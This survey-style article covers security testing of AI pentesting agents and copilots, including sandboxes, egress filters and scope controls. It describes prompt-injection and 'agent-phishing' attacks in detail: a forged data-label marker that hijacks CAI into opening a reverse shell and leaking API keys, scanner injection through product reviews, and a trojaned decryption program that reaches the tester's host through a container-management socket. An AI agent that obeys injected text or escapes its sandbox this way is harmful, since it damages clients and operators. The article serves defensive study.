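# Penetration testing of AI copilots and autonomous agents used by security teams and scanner vendors

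## Agentic security tools and the boundaries they depend on

An agentic security tool is a security product in which a large language model chooses and runs actions, such as scanning a network or analysing code, instead of only answering questions. Security teams use these tools to investigate alerts, and penetration-testing firms and scanner vendors use them to look for weaknesses in their customers' systems. Most of the research is recent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted two papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

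An agentic security tool holds credentials, runs attack software and reads material that strangers wrote. Its operator therefore relies on boundaries, which are controls on what the agent can reach or do. A boundary can be an isolated environment for the agent's commands, a filter on its network traffic, a check on who owns a target, or a person who approves each risky step.

### Permission and scope

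A penetration test, or pentest, is an attack on a computer system that its owner has ordered. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a standard reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the work into four phases. During planning, the testers and the owner agree on rules and goals before any testing starts. During discovery, the testers list the machines and services they can reach and compare them with databases of known weaknesses. During the attack phase, they try to exploit what they found, and a success often reveals more of the network, which sends them back to discovery. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. Because the tests use real attacks on real systems, Scarfone and colleagues warn that skilled testers can lower the risk of damage but never remove it.

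In most countries, penetration testing without permission is a crime. Permission is set out in a document called the rules of engagement, which authorises testers to carry out defined activities without asking each time. Scarfone and colleagues' template covers testing hours, authorised tools, data handling, people to call and the criteria for halting the test. It also lists the addresses that testers may attack and an "exclude list" of systems that they may not. The permitted systems and actions together make up the scope.

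A client can only give permission for what it controls, so testers should verify that the public addresses on their list belong to the client. The British government's guidance on *Vulnerability and penetration testing* also requires explicit consent from any outside supplier whose software the test covers, and an agreement that hired testers will stop at once if they disrupt the service.

The software used in an attack does not show whether the attack is authorised. ARTEX, PentAGI and several similar frameworks began as legitimate pentesting tools, but criminals now use them too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 hosts.

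A human tester can call the client when the rules of engagement are unclear, but an agent has only its instructions and the limits enforced by the surrounding software, so someone has to turn the rules into a form that a machine can check. The 2026 *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, lists this step first, followed by validating network addresses and domain names. The standard has 173 requirements in eight domains, including 26 on enforcing scope and 23 on resisting manipulation. It is still at version 0.1.0. OWASP runs no certification body and accepts self-assessment, so a vendor's claim to conform may rest only on the vendor's own checks.

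### Scanners, copilots and pentesting agents

Conventional scanners follow fixed code. Tenable's Nessus, for example, probes machines and compares what it finds with a library of known flaws. Such scanners check only whether a flaw might exist, and they produce many false alarms. A pentester must exploit a flaw to confirm it.

Security copilots work alongside a human analyst. They read code, logs or alerts, and may propose or take actions. Microsoft Security Copilot, for example, summarises incidents and answers an analyst's questions about them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers such advice a sensible starting point. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the defensive tasks that are safest to automate are often those that advise a person without changing the system.

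A pentesting agent looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. CAI, a current open-source example, coordinates several specialised agents and works with many models. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents and How They Are Used in Pentesting* (2026), which draws on research by engineers at the testing firm Synack, describes an agent that picks a port scanner, then a password cracker, then a tool for sending web requests, with no human involved between steps. Some firms keep people more involved. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *AI-Augmented Pentesting* offers autonomous agents for testing web applications, while the firm's staff set the scope and interpret the results.

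*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes how pentesting agents grew out of copilots, which suggested next steps to a human operator, into systems that carry out the steps themselves. PentestGPT, one of the first such copilots, produced only text, so a person had to type in each command and paste back the result. This was slow, but it let the person check each command before it reached the target. Agents that run commands themselves remove that check unless someone builds a replacement.

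The three kinds of tool also fail differently when a target feeds them misleading text. A scanner may record the wrong result, since its reactions are fixed in advance, though a bug in its code can still make it vulnerable. A copilot that only advises may give bad advice, which the analyst has a chance to catch. The misleading text can change what an agent does next.

### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical test of a small online shop, the testers want to know whether one customer can open another customer's orders. The client has put the web application in scope, supplied logins for two made-up customers, and excluded the outside company that processes card payments.

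The software around the model, called the harness, has two main parts. The orchestrator holds the plan, the keys and the memory, and exchanges text with the model. The worker runs commands against the shop, ideally inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what those commands can affect. One turn goes like this:

1. Observe. The worker fetches some of the shop's pages, and the orchestrator adds their text to the model's context, which is everything the model takes in when it produces its next output.
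2. Plan. From the task, the scope, the notes so far and the new pages, the model generates a next step: log in as the first customer and request an order that belongs to the second.
3. Run a tool. The orchestrator compares this step with the scope, if its developers built in such a check, and passes it to the worker, which sends the request.
4. Read the result. The shop's reply comes back as text and joins the context. If it contains the second customer's order, the orchestrator saves a finding. If the shop refuses, the orchestrator notes that instead, and the next plan starts from there.

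The cycle repeats until the agent has covered its task or used up its time or budget. The orchestrator then assembles the report. Each part of the system would give an intruder something different:

| Part | Where it sits in the shop test | What a takeover would give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | On the testers' side, outside the sandbox | The plan, the keys and control of every worker |
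| Worker | Inside the sandbox, with a network route to the shop | Attack tools and a place to run them from |
| Credentials | The two shop logins go to the worker; the key for the model provider stays with the orchestrator | Whatever each login or key opens |
| Memory | Notes that the orchestrator keeps between turns | Influence over later turns, and a record of the client's weaknesses |
| Report | With the orchestrator, then with the client | A list of unrepaired flaws, or the chance to hide one |

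A component's blast radius is everything an attacker could reach or damage after taking it over. The NCSC counts every credential available to an agent as part of the agent's blast radius, including sessions that are already logged in. One remedy in its interim advice of August 2026 is a proxy that adds the credential to a request after it leaves the agent, so the agent can use the credential without ever holding it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice in detail.

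*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, September 2026), a survey, sorts 20 frameworks into single-agent and multi-agent types. ARACNE, a single-agent system, plans and runs commands in one loop with a terminal. AutoPentest has a supervisor agent that assigns jobs to specialised workers. This classification describes how work is divided, but it is little guide to security, because a supervisor and its workers can be separate prompts to the same model, running in one process with one set of keys. The supervisor and its workers also need a security boundary between them, because the workers handle whatever the target sends back.

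### Sandboxes and the ways around them

Most sandboxes are either virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine runs a separate guest operating system with its own kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces the security rules for everything else. A container is a group of programs that runs on the host's kernel but has its own view of files, processes and the network. Containers use fewer resources than virtual machines, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can let a program escape into the host. Escaping from a virtual machine usually requires a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines, or a carelessly configured connection between guest and host.

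Containers can also have careless connections. The best-known is the container-management socket, a local channel that programs use to control the software that starts and stops containers, such as Docker. That software normally has administrator rights over the host. A developer may pass the socket into an agent's container so that the agent can start extra containers for its tools. Whoever controls the agent's container can then start a new one with access to the host's files, so the sandbox no longer isolates the agent from the host.

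Egress control is a filter outside the agent that limits which network destinations the agent can reach. The NCSC recommends denying all connections by default and permitting only those the work requires, with a proxy that requires manual approval where a fixed list would be too crude. The lowest level of its four-level scale allows unrestricted access, while the highest allows no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. For the shop test, the worker's list could contain only the shop and perhaps a source of software updates. The filter is kept outside because an intruder who takes over the sandbox may be able to change any setting inside it.

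Server-side request forgery is an older web attack in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to an address the outsider chooses. Because the request comes from the server, it can reach internal services that trust the server but would reject requests from outside. Pentesting agents are exposed to a version of this attack because much of their work is following up addresses they find on a target. If a page on the target's site links to an address inside the testers' own network, an agent that follows the link starts probing that network. An egress filter prevents this only if it covers internal addresses as well as the public internet.

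Indirect prompt injection needs no such request. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. On the shop's site, the instructions could be in a product review or a comment in the page's code. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers can mark where each begins and ends and train models to treat them differently, but the model still has to interpret whether a given sentence is an instruction to follow.

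### Why the risks are sharper for security tools

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's ACSC and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers agents in general IT. The NCSC advises organisations to consider what would happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its scope or was manipulated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Even an agent that books meetings can fail in all of these ways, but the failures are more likely and more damaging in a security tool.

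Security agents routinely process hostile input, whereas an email assistant receives a malicious message only occasionally. A pentesting agent constantly reads the output of systems that somebody else controls, and a copilot that analyses malware or attack logs reads text that attackers wrote. T Y and Nath consider an adversary who can influence this material to be the most realistic threat to deployed pentesting agents. Defenders will also set some of the traps. The NCSC's November advice on ARTEX-like tools recommends planting decoys that use up an agent's time and attempts, and authorised agents will run into those decoys too.

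A pentesting agent is more valuable to hijack than a meeting scheduler because it already has working scanners and exploit programs installed, along with a model that can operate them. An attacker who takes over the scheduler still has to find a way to cause harm using calendar access.

In a test that simulates a malicious insider, the client gives the testers access to its internal network and often a user account. British government guidance suggests that the client might also mark the testers' network addresses as trustworthy, so that its staff do not mistake the test for a real attack. This is sensible for a human team, but if someone hijacks an agent that works from one of those addresses, the client's monitoring may ignore the attack.

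Commercial chatbots often refuse to help break into computers, which would make a pentesting agent useless, so testers tend to want models that refuse less. In a recent evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, hardened company network in every completed run, though the institute had not planted any route for them to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards disabled. The result shows how capable a hijacked agent may be, with little chance that its model will refuse the attacker's request. It does not show that these models could evade a good security team, because the simulation was not a live company with defenders on duty.

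### Trust boundaries, and why chatbot guardrails fit badly

T Y and Nath group attack entry points by three trust boundaries. The model boundary lies between the underlying language model and the framework built on it, and attackers cross it by poisoning training data or tampering with fine-tuning. The context boundary separates trusted instructions from everything that arrives while the agent runs, including responses from the target, retrieved documents and saved memory. The execution boundary is where generated text becomes commands and other real actions.

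In the shop test, a malicious product review would cross the context boundary when the orchestrator adds the page to the model's context, and the execution boundary when the worker runs the resulting command. A defence at either boundary could stop the attack, and a well-built harness has defences at both.

The survey rates each of 20 frameworks on six categories of attack, based on published designs and without attacking any of the frameworks. For run-time attacks, which include prompt injection, 15 of the 20 are rated "High", meaning direct exposure with no explicitly reported mitigation. A framework can therefore be rated "High" because its developers did not report a defence they had built.

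The ratings are also sometimes inconsistent. T Y and Nath attribute training-stage weaknesses mainly to the underlying model, yet they rate AutoAttacker "Medium" and CHECKMATE "Low" for these weaknesses even though they list GPT-4 as the model for both. The map of boundaries is more useful than the scores, but experiments are needed to measure how often such attacks succeed.

The survey's argument about guardrails is more convincing because it rests on how the tools work. Guardrails are the filters and rules that developers put around a model. Most were built for chatbots, on the assumptions that a person is supervising, each exchange is a single turn, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. None of these holds for a pentesting agent, which runs long campaigns with little supervision, takes input from systems that an adversary may control, and turns its output into shell commands.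 Checking each step separately is not enough, because an attack called STAC, which the survey cites, chains together tool calls that each look harmless.

Another difficulty is the tiny difference in meaning between a permitted command and a forbidden one, which T Y and Nath call "policy proximity". A filter that looks for dangerous content will find it in nearly everything a pentester does. Scanning the shop and scanning the excluded payment company may take the same command with a different address at the end, so a filter that judges meaning has very little information to tell them apart.

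T Y and Nath conclude that the field needs guardrails that can assess a command's intent, context and authorisation. Such guardrails would help, but an egress filter is a simpler solution to part of the problem. The two scanning commands mean nearly the same thing but have different destinations, which the filter can compare exactly without interpreting the commands. The NCSC similarly advises organisations not to rely on prompts or a model's internal safeguards alone, but to add technical controls around them.

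Exact filters can't separate an allowed action from a forbidden one when both are requests to the same address. For example, the rules of engagement may let the agent read one order in the shop's database but not delete all of them. The operator then has to restrict what the agent's login can do on the shop's side, or have a person approve the step before the worker runs it.

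## Prompt injection from the tested website: the CAI experiments and PortSwigger's scanner labs

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025), published in August 2025, describes how a website can take control of a machine that is testing it with CAI, an open-source pentesting agent. The weakness was found by Per Mannermaa Rynning of Oracle, who reported it to the project. Rynning's coauthor, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, is a CAI developer at Alias Robotics, the company that develops the agent.

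### From a web page to a command

The researchers set up a web server and told CAI to examine it. The agent first requested the headers (the technical details sent before a page), which were those of an ordinary Python web server. It then fetched the page, which contained a false vulnerability notice, formatted like a system message, and an encoded command that would supposedly exploit the flaw. The agent reported a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it.

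The command would have opened a reverse shell, a connection from the tester's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. The researchers stopped the run at that point, less than 20 seconds after the first request.

The attack worked even though CAI already labelled outside text as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that the label backfired because the model took it as a sign that the text was trustworthy, but this is a guess, since they report no trial without the label. Two of their printed attacks suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the label offers little protection because it is ordinary text that an attacker can copy. Both attacks begin with a forged copy of the marker that ends the labelled block, so whatever follows seems to come from outside it.

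The execution boundary also failed. The agent had decoded the command, so its effect was no longer hidden, but running an exploit was part of the agent's assignment, and there was no separate check on the model's choice before the command reached the shell.

In another version of the attack, the agent sent the attacker its environment variables, the settings that a program passes to the commands it starts. These included an API key, which lets anyone who has it use a paid service at the owner's expense. CAI ran its commands where they could read that key. If the harness had kept its keys with the orchestrator, away from the worker, the attack would have exposed much less.

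An egress filter would have helped only partly. The attacker's listener ran on the same machine as the website, so a filter that allowed all traffic to the target would have let the reverse shell through. A filter limited to the website's port would have blocked the shell but still let the stolen variables out, because they travelled in a normal web request to the site under test.

### Fourteen variants, ten attempts each

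Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested 14 variants, which they sort into seven families. Most of the families differ in how they disguise the command.

| Family | How the command reaches the shell | Variants | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | The page presents it as an instruction to run | 2 | 20 of 20 |
| Encoding | The agent decodes it first | 4 | 39 of 40 |
| Variable indirection | The shell assembles it from variables | 2 | 19 of 20 |
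| Deferred execution | The agent writes it into a script, then runs the script | 2 | 18 of 20 |
| Look-alike characters | Unicode characters that resemble ordinary letters disguise it | 2 | 17 of 20 |
| Python subprocess | Python code starts it, avoiding limits on the shell | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| Comments | It sits in a code comment or documentation | 1 | 7 of 10 |

The study's headline success rate of 100% means that each of the 14 variants worked at least once. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded.

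Either figure shows that CAI had a serious problem, but neither is a good estimate for pentesting agents in general. The researchers tested one framework and do not name the language model behind it, which matters because models differ enormously in how often they follow injected text. They also describe the starting condition as "unprotected" in the results but say elsewhere that CAI's earlier guardrails were switched on. Ten attempts with one text measure the model's randomness more than they measure how many different texts would work.

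### The four-layer defence

The researchers then added defences to CAI, in four layers:

1. A container in which the agent's commands can run. This does nothing to stop an injection, but it limits the blast radius.
2. A filter on the tools that fetch web pages. It searches each response for signs of injection before the model receives it, and returns an error if it finds any. It also puts a new data-only label around outside content.
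3. A block on writing certain scripts to disk, aimed at those that decode a hidden command and run it. This targets the deferred-execution family.
4. Checks on the model's input and output. The input check combines pattern matching with analysis by an AI model. The output check blocks web requests that would insert the result of a shell command, which is how the environment variables got out.

With the guardrails on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The researchers measured an average delay of 12.3 milliseconds, 47.2 megabytes of extra memory and a rise in processor use from 23.4% to 25.1%. A delay that short leaves little time for a call to a language model, so the guardrails probably relied mostly on pattern matching.

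The CAI paper reports no results with only one layer switched on at a time, so readers can't tell which layer stopped which attack, or whether some layers stopped any. It also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% but describes no test behind it. Measuring that rate for a pentesting tool would require a large sample of real engagements, because encoded strings and odd shell syntax are very common in legitimate work.

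The bigger weakness is that the same people wrote the attacks and the filter. The filter looks for a particular phrase next to a piece of shell syntax, and that phrase appears in two of the three attacks whose text they printed. Zero successes in 140 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, but only for the 14 texts tested. Because CAI is open source, anyone can read the filter and write a new attack, and the result puts no bound on how often that attack would succeed.

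Earlier defences did badly in that kind of test. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a 2025 team led by Milad Nasr attacked 12 published defences with text adapted to each one. The attacks' success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call their own defence fragile and expect new bypasses. This fits the evidence better than their claim of "complete mitigation".

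### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting (XSS), a web attack in which someone saves a script in a field meant for ordinary text, such as a comment box. When another visitor opens the page, the browser runs the script as if it belonged to the site. In both attacks, software treats a stranger's data as instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning predict that prompt injection, like XSS, will take decades to bring under control.

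The comparison works well for how the attack gets in, since the same product review could carry either kind of attack, but it works badly for the remedy. Browsers follow a formal grammar in which particular characters begin a script, so a website can replace those characters with harmless codes and the browser will always display the review as text. In English, any sentence might be an instruction, depending on the context, so a developer has no equivalent characters to replace.

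Another difference is that a pentesting agent often needs to try things it finds on the target, whereas a browser never needs to run a script from the comments. A site can therefore forbid such scripts without losing anything.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning blame prompt injection on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its attention mechanism does weight each token, or piece of text, by how well it matches the others, with no term in the formula for who wrote it. But transformer models differ noticeably in how easily they can be hijacked, so the design alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is.

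### Logged-in scanners

PortSwigger, which makes the Burp Suite testing software, prefers to compare prompt injection to cross-site request forgery, in which an outsider gets a logged-in person's browser to send a request that the outsider has no right to send. *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, part of PortSwigger's teaching material for its 2026 practice labs, applies this comparison to scanners that log in to a site, crawl it and use a language model to decide what to test next. By that description, these scanners are pentesting agents. The comparison draws attention to the agent's privileges, which the operator can limit even if the model remains easy to fool.

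In the CAI experiment, the attacker controlled the whole server, whereas in PortSwigger's scenarios the attacker is any user who can leave a comment or a review. The site's owner may be an honest client who ordered the scan, in which case the client suffers most of the damage.

If the scanner in the earlier shop example has logged in as an administrator, instructions hidden in a product review could make it delete users or change their settings. These requests would come from a valid session, so the shop would probably accept them.

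The scanner reads private data as a normal part of the test, for example on an administrator's settings page. The injected text then leads the scanner to disclose the data by copying it into a public place, such as the review section, where the attacker can read it by visiting the site. An egress filter is supposed to allow this traffic, because it passes only between the scanner and the shop.

The scanner can also relay requests to internal systems. Many sites put a routing server in front of several internal services, and some of these routers choose a service based on a name in the request. If the router accepts names it should reject, an altered request can reach a service that isn't open to the public. PortSwigger describes scanners as a programmable form of server-side request forgery because they can build almost any request. A filter that checks only the destination address can miss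 this, since the request goes to the permitted server. The harness would also have to check that the name in the request is in scope.

PortSwigger notes that a direct instruction to delete a user is less likely to work than text disguised as a legitimate request, such as a security finding that needs verification. This disguise suits a scanner because scanners are built to verify findings.

These exercises use sites built to be vulnerable and come with no success rates. They show that the attack is possible and how it works, but not how often it succeeds against a commercial product.

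Like the NCSC, PortSwigger advises operators to put controls around the model instead of relying on it to refuse. The scanner should have a dedicated test account with only the permissions the current test requires, and the application should enforce access rules itself. This advice is sensible, except that clients often order a scan to find out whether the access rules work, so the operator can't count on them to contain the scanner. Testing a copy of the site with made-up data avoids the problem, as does a separate proxy that blocks destructive requests.

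### Success rates in 2026

The largest public test of indirect prompt injection so far was a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer.

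Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents that called software tools were the easiest to hijack, at 4.82%, and coding agents were the hardest, at 2.51%. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that successes accumulated steadily, with no sign of a plateau.

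Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also switched off outside filters. But the rates include every participant's crude first attempts, and a real attacker would reuse whatever had worked. When the organisers re-ran the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken the other models rarely worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL did.

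Automated attackers have improved since. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two methods, GCG and TAP, on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. GCG uses a model's internal weights to search for strings of tokens, which usually look like gibberish. TAP uses a second language model to write readable attacks and revise them based on the target's responses. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded only 4.7% of the time, but when the researchers ran the search four times, at least one attack worked on 30% of the pairs.

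Repeated attempts matter on newer models too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives July figures from a benchmark of indirect injection. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower measured figure suggests that the model fails mainly in certain scenarios and resists repeated attempts in others. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external version of this kind of benchmark.

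In the newest experiments, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a swarm of 16 attacking agents that share notes and copy from each other's best attempts. Each agent gets 20 tries per scenario, for a total of up to 320. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90%, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 99%. The attacker's strength made a large difference. Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, did not break Argon once within the first 150 tries.

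| Source | Model | One attempt, or average | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | – |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | – |
| Hofer and colleagues | GPT-5 | 4.7% | 30% (4 searches) |
| Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 tries) |
| Schneier on Security | Muse Spark | – | 16.5% (15 tries) |
| Schneier on Security | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% (15 tries) |
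| Schneier on Security | GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% (15 tries) |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 34% (up to 320 tries) |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3 | – | 99% (up to 320 tries) |

The results in these rows can't be compared directly, because each team used different tasks, attackers and definitions of success. GPT-5, for example, scores 4.7% in Hofer and colleagues' test and 26.3% in *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark. Even the ranking of closely related models can differ between tests. On the benchmark that Schneier cites, Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Sol the strongest. In OpenAI's own tests, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports, Luna did best at 2.94% and Sol worst at 3.77%.

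The attacker's training can also skew comparisons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and warns that Shade was trained against Claude models. A recent model doesn't guarantee a low success rate for attacks. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), where coding agents controlled robot arms, indirect injection succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases with models from the GPT-6 family.

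### Detecting and filtering injected text

Hofer and colleagues also looked at what the successful texts had in common. Against Qwen3-4B, crude claims of authority were often enough, such as a fake administrator's order to drop the current task, and a filter can look for such language. These orders mostly failed against GPT-5. The attacks that worked on it resembled material it would normally read during its task, such as a bill whose payment details benefited the attacker, or a notice that a certain file had to be deleted before the calendar would accept changes.

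This is a problem for filters that search incoming text for suspicious wording, because as models learn to ignore obvious attacks, the attacks that still work are those a filter is least likely to recognise. On a tested website, the equivalent might be setup instructions for the site's API, which an agent has good reason to follow.

Filtering is harder still for a pentesting agent because suspicious text is often what it is looking for. If an earlier intruder has left a malicious script in the shop's reviews, a filter that removes the script also removes the evidence. CAI's filter returns an error when it detects an injection, so a site's owner could keep the agent from reading much of the site by scattering harmless text that triggers the filter. A safer design would save the suspect page for a human tester and let the agent continue without it.

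Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text from determining which actions an agent takes. An email assistant can often work this way, because its steps follow from the user's request. A pentesting agent chooses its next step from what the target just returned, so strict separation would make it much less useful. Outside controls, such as an egress filter, can still check the agent's actions.

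### What these rates mean for pentesting agents

In most of these tests, the attacker wants the agent to do something unrelated to its task or plainly against the user's interests. A model can resist by noticing either of these signs, but they are much less useful to a pentesting agent. Downloading a program from a stranger's server and running it would be alarming in an email assistant, but it may be routine in a pentest.

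There is some older evidence that prompt injection from a target matters. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes attempts to disrupt attacking agents with planted text. The agents ignored imitations of their own reasoning format and long warnings that their actions were illegal, but they readily ran untrusted code from remote sources, much like unskilled human hackers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes a defence called Mantis, which exploits the same weakness by planting prompt injections for intruding agents to read.

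The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found something similar in a general-purpose agent. Its report *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with five malicious goals. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% after 25 attempts, and attacks often succeeded in getting the agent to download and run a malicious script. In a separate comparison, attacks written specifically for the model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. These figures are out of date, but tailored attacks still matter for open-source pentesting agents, because anyone can study their prompts and practise against a private copy.

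Kurakin and colleagues' experiment is probably the closest of the new ones to a pentest, although its scenarios involve tasks such as tutoring and health tracking. Its attackers try to make the model take random, harmless actions, so that it can't resist just by recognising harm. Recognising harm is also little help to a pentesting agent whose developers have chosen a model that seldom refuses to attack. However, the actions in the experiment are unrelated to the user's task, which gives the model a clue that an agent looking for exploits often lacks.

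Other differences make a general rate too pessimistic. Participants in the competition could read the agent's conversation, while a website's owner normally sees only the agent's requests. Production systems may also have filters that the researchers switched off. In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's external defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with GLM-5.3, succeeding in 6 of 80 scenarios with 25 tries at each. The attacker, tasks and number of tries differed from the main experiment, so the result doesn't show how much the filters contributed.

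A hostile server can change its replies during the test, an advantage the competition ruled out. It can behave normally at first, as in the CAI demonstration, and wait for the agent to request something useful.

Published rates can therefore help a pentest firm choose between models that went through the same test, and they are a good reason to doubt any vendor who promises immunity. They don't give the probability that a particular site will hijack a particular agent, which depends on the harness and the task as much as on the model. They also don't cover attacks that need no injected instruction, in which a target misleads the agent with false but ordinary-looking results.

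## Ten open-source pentesting agents attacked by their targets

*Red Teaming the AI Red-team* (Pasquini and Bazyli) describes attacks on ten popular open-source pentesting agents, launched from the systems the agents were testing. As in the CAI study, a hostile target first takes over the agent, but most of the paper examines how far the attacker can get afterwards and whether they can reach the tester's own computer. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to twelve tools.

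All four researchers work at Cracken, which sells an AI-driven security-testing platform, so their employer competes with some of these projects. But outsiders can check the findings because the tools are open source and the paper lists the exact version of each.

### The attacker's position

The attacker in the study controls the target and can put anything on it, but has no other access and doesn't know who is running the test or which tool they are using.

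The researchers installed each tool with its default settings, then switched on any optional sandbox or guardrail and changed the default passwords. They also assumed that the operator wipes the worker after every engagement, although few of the tools enforce or suggest this. These choices favour the tools, so careless installation alone does not explain the results.

Pasquini and colleagues write that none of the tools involves human approval, yet their own feature comparison lists an optional approval step for RedAmon. According to RedAmon's documentation, this step pauses the agent before it uses high-impact tools, including the command shell, and asks the user to allow or deny the action. The study doesn't show whether an attentive user would have stopped the attack at this step.

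### A file worth running

PentAGI is one of the most popular of the twelve tools. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an orchestrator that coordinates three specialist agents, one of which runs commands in containers. In Pasquini and Bazyli's example, PentAGI tests a website and finds a developers' page that offers a small decoding program. The agent downloads the program, examines its machine code with standard analysis tools and runs it. In the background, the program opens a reverse shell that gives the attacker control of the container. PentAGI has given that container access to the container-management socket, which the attacker uses to take over the operator's machine.

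In the paper's main example, a web server has left a developers' folder open to the public. The folder contains encrypted password files, a program that decrypts them, a manual that describes the program as the only way to open such files, and a build log that seems to have leaked the master password by accident. Nothing there tells the agent to run the program. The agent runs it in pursuit of its user's goal, because a pentester's job is to find out whether an intruder could get at the passwords, and running the program is the obvious way to find out.

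Defences against prompt injection look for instructions to the agent, and this folder contains none. Labelling the folder's contents as data wouldn't help either, because the agent already treats them as data and draws a reasonable conclusion from them. The researchers call the technique "agent-phishing", after the emails that persuade people to open malicious attachments.

The agents did check the program first. In the slides, the attackers lightly disguised the malicious part and wrote function names and comments that fitted the story. For the paper, they removed the malicious code. The program does decrypt passwords, but it has a memory bug of a kind that programmers often introduce by accident, and one of the encrypted files triggers the bug and carries the attacker's command. The agent sees the expected password and a normal exit. Even running the program just to look at the file's details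 sets off the attack, so an agent that tries the program out before trusting it is still attacked.

Pasquini and colleagues tried three such stories on six language models that were current in June 2026, using the prompts and tools of ten of the agents. The attacker's code ran in 176 of 180 trials (97.8%).

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 30 |
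| GLM-5.1 | 30 of 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 of 30 |

In the four failures, the model refused to begin a penetration test. No agent that started the test spotted the trap, although the researchers had told the agents the environment was untrusted.

These rates are far higher than the injection rates for leading models in the previous section, but they come from only three stories, each on a server built around it, with one trial per combination of story, agent and model. An agent on a large network might spend its time elsewhere and never open the folder. The researchers also rebuilt the agents inside a shared framework for these trials, so the rates reflect the models with those prompts more than the finished products, although the researchers also verified attacks by hand on the real tools. They report no trials with the same program and a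 weaker story, which would have shown how much the story contributes.

Pasquini also led the earlier work on Mantis. The new paper dismisses Mantis-style injections as mostly ineffective against modern models. That claim is too strong, given the success of Google DeepMind's attack swarm, but agent-phishing would still be a problem even for a model that ignored every injected instruction.

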